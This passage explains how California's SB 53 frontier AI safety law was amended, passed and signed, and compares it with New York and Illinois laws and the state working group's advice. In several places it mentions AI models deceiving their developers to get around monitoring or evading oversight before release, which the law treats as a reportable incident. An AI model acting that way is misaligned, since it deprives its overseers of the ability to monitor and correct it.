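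New York adopted the same revenue threshold as California. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the payments news site The Paypers, reports that the state's law will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York bill that Bennett had compared with SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the law allows up to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days. The shared threshold makes it easier for a company to know whether it is covered in both states, but it does not show that $500 million is the right threshold, because New York may simply have followed California.

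Unlike California, Illinois adopted an audit requirement. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, two years earlier than California's deleted provision would have. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require such audits, which suggests that the audit requirement Bennett had admired in New York's bill did not become law. If enough qualified firms exist by 2028, the worry about an immature audit market will look overstated.

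## From the committee to the governor's signature

SB 53 changed more on the Assembly floor on 5 September than it had in the Appropriations Committee. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed 13 changes without dating them. Only two, the $500 million threshold and the removal of the audits, match the official results of the Appropriations hearing on 29 August. Wiener seems to have made the other 11 on 5 September.

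### What changed on 5 September

The table shows the main changes apart from the two tiers of developers.

| Subject | 17 July and 2 September texts | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
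| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published, with redactions | Summaries sent confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Override of local rules | No | Yes |

The evidence for the dates is better for some rows than for others. In the floor analysis of the 2 September text, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still wrote that the Attorney General would receive incident reports and redefine large developers, and that contractors would be protected. The analysis doesn't help date the penalty figures, because staff described the amount as "unspecified", a word the committee had already used in July, before its members filled in the figures.

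The main evidence that the penalty, the internal-use assessments and the local rules were floor amendments is that the Appropriations results sheet mentions none of them. Wiener also named the penalty and the confidential assessments among the "recent amendments" when he presented the bill on 11 September, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing. But he mentioned the $500 million threshold in the same passage, so he was not separating the floor amendments from the earlier ones.

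The July scale of penalties had a maximum of $10,000 for the mildest violations and a grace period for correcting some of them. The signed law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a single cap of $1 million for all violations and no grace period. The maximum for a harmless mistake therefore rose a hundredfold, while the maximum for knowingly creating a serious danger a second time fell by 90 percent. The fine must depend on how severe the violation is, so a late document should not lead to a fine anywhere near $1 million. For the worst violations, though, the cap is low. It equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and much less for the largest. The fines are also for breaking the law's own rules, not for the damage a developer's model does. Wiener's office pointed out in a press release on the State Senate website that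 the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

Developers also have to report fewer incidents to the state. They must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, and they no longer have to report a model that crosses one of their own danger thresholds. They must still report a model that, outside of testing, deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

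The change to internal-use assessments matters because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, so independent researchers cannot use them to learn about unreleased models.

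The amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who include many of the people hired to look for dangers. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the examples of auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53, but that law covers reports of illegal conduct, so it may not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

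SB 53 overrides only those city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The emergency office can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

Several smaller amendments limited what counts as a catastrophe or a violation. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion damage threshold. Developers do not have to count the risk that a model repeats information already available elsewhere in much the same form, or risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

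### Back to the Privacy Committee

Assembly Rule 77.2 allows a bill to go back to committee after substantial amendments on the floor. On 8 September Josh Lowenthal, who was presiding, used the rule for three bills, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2025). He sent SB 53 to the Privacy Committee and an unrelated bill, SB 733, to Appropriations. LegiScan's history of SB 53 shows no second referral to Appropriations, though he could presumably have sent it there as well.

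The Appropriations Committee's members therefore never voted on the costs of the final text, although its staff appear to have looked at them, since the last Assembly floor analysis attributes its new estimates for the emergency office and the Department of Technology to the committee. Senators had older figures from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which repeated the August estimate of what the Department of Justice would spend on reviewing incident reports, a job the bill no longer gave that department.

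The Privacy Committee heard the bill on 11 September, after the Assembly had waived the usual notice. Bauer-Kahan allowed two witnesses on each side, two minutes each. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce spoke for only a few seconds, thanking Wiener for his work and referring members to the Chamber's letter for its remaining concerns.

Most of the questions came from Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair. She asked whether malicious developers with revenues under $500 million would stay "under the radar". Wiener replied that he did not want to burden startups as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that someone determined to ignore a law can break any law. Bauer-Kahan added that whistleblowers could alert the state to dangers that a company would not disclose. Whistleblowing is a partial answer at best, since it works only if a dangerous developer employs someone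 in a safety role who is willing to report it.

Dixon voted for the bill anyway, and it passed 12 to 1. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican who had supported the whistleblower and CalCompute version in July, voted no. Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson cast no recorded vote. Wicks, who had not voted when the same committee first heard the bill, voted yes.

The hearing also produced the clearest public evidence of talks with the governor's office. Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before amending the bill on the floor. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the administration and others. Both men wanted the bill to look like a consensus, but they spoke publicly, and the administration could have denied the talks. Neither said when the talks began or which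 changes the administration wanted, so their remarks connect the governor's office to the September amendments as a package, not to any particular one.

### Anthropic's endorsement and the remaining objections

Anthropic, whose transparency proposal was the source of the original $100 million threshold, had endorsed the bill by the hearing. In its letter, it said it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also said that it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches.

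Anthropic's main argument for the bill was that, without a law, companies building increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. If every large developer had to publish its commitments and keep them, none would gain by abandoning its own. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a company that wanted to spend less on safety could still write itself a weaker framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The argument was also convenient for Anthropic, which expected to comply by continuing what it already did.

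Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he said that he could not speak for them. Their trade groups had taken one. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. Apart from the objection to regulating by company size, the latter three had five main complaints:

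- The bill did not say clearly enough that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.
- Reports on internal use every three months were unnecessary and would give hackers and foreign governments something to steal.
- Existing law already protected whistleblowers, and a "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for a new protection.
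- The 15-day deadline for incident reports was still too inflexible.
- A fine of up to $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct violations.

The text already partly met two of these. Developers could propose a different schedule for the internal-use summaries, and they had to include only a short description in an incident report, which they could amend later. The trade groups also quoted the working group's advice that companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully. That advice concerned public disclosure, so it only weakly supports an objection to confidential summaries, although the emergency office would still have to keep them secure.

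The complaint about modified models is stronger. AI companies often build on one another's models, especially when the weights are public, and the law does not specify where the original developer's responsibility ends. The complaint about paperwork was also reasonable, because the September amendments removed the lower caps and the grace period that had addressed it in July.

### The final votes and the signature

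The full Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, with 14 members not voting. The Senate analysis gives a provisional count of 45 to 7, so all the votes added afterwards seem to have been in favour. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, with three members not voting. This was the Senate's first vote on the safety duties, and none of its committees had held a hearing on them.

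In its statement *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, urged Newsom to sign the bill and "make CalCompute a reality." CalCompute would also need funding from the legislature.

Newsom received the bill on 23 September and signed it on 29 September. He said in his announcement that California could protect its communities while letting its AI industry thrive, and that the law struck this balance.

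The signed law addresses some of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047 better than others. He had asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 53 drew on the report he had commissioned and was designed to collect more evidence. But it still concentrates on the largest models, using the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and doesn't consider whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. His veto message also said that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". SB 53's penalties are fairly clear, but a $1 million cap is hard to call severe for companies of this size. The biggest difference between the two bills is that SB 53 doesn't ban the release of dangerous models and lets the company decide whether to release them.

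### How the law compares with the working group's advice

The law follows the working group most closely on transparency. The group compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Developers no longer have to give their reasons for releasing a particular model, although the group had recommended that they do so. The framework only has to explain how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model.

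The group had also warned that a capable model might learn to get around oversight before its release, so oversight of internal testing was critical. The confidential summaries address this concern, but outside experts will not see them, and the group thought those experts should have access to what companies know about their models.

On incident reporting, the law adopts the group's combination of mandatory and voluntary reports. The emergency office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The law's definition of an incident departs from the spirit of the group's advice. The group wanted reports to build up evidence, and near misses are useful evidence, but three of the law's four categories require actual harm. Only the fourth, deception by a model, covers dangers before anyone is hurt. Developers may report other incidents voluntarily.

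The **whistleblower** rules follow the group's suggestion that protection could cover reports of dangers that break no existing law. They also help employees in court. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. But the threshold for protection is high. Someone worried that a model could seriously injure 20 people would not be reporting a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Dropping protection for contractors also fits badly with the group's support for outside testing.

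The match is weakest on adjustable scope. The group wanted the law to keep up with the technology, and the Attorney General's power to issue regulations would have helped. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass as a new law. When making recommendations, the department must consider several of the group's criteria for a good threshold. Leaving the decision to elected legislators is defensible, because it determines which companies the state can fine. But SB 53 took almost nine months to pass, and training methods can change a good deal in that time.

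### The law in 2026

The law took effect in January 2026, but the public will get little official information about its first year. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office and the Attorney General do not have to begin their annual reports until 1 January 2027, and those will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. An absence of publicly known incident reports in 2026 would therefore not mean that developers had no incidents to report.

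The companies' frameworks and transparency reports are public, but they are weak evidence that SB 53 has changed what companies do, because several large developers were publishing similar documents before the law required it. Stronger evidence would be a developer publishing more after having published little before, or the Attorney General suing a developer for ignoring its own framework. Such a lawsuit is likely only if the Attorney General's office pays close attention to documents it has no duty to audit.

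The Department of Technology must also make its first recommendations on the law's scope by 1 January 2027. This will be the first official review of whether the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue still cover the right developers.
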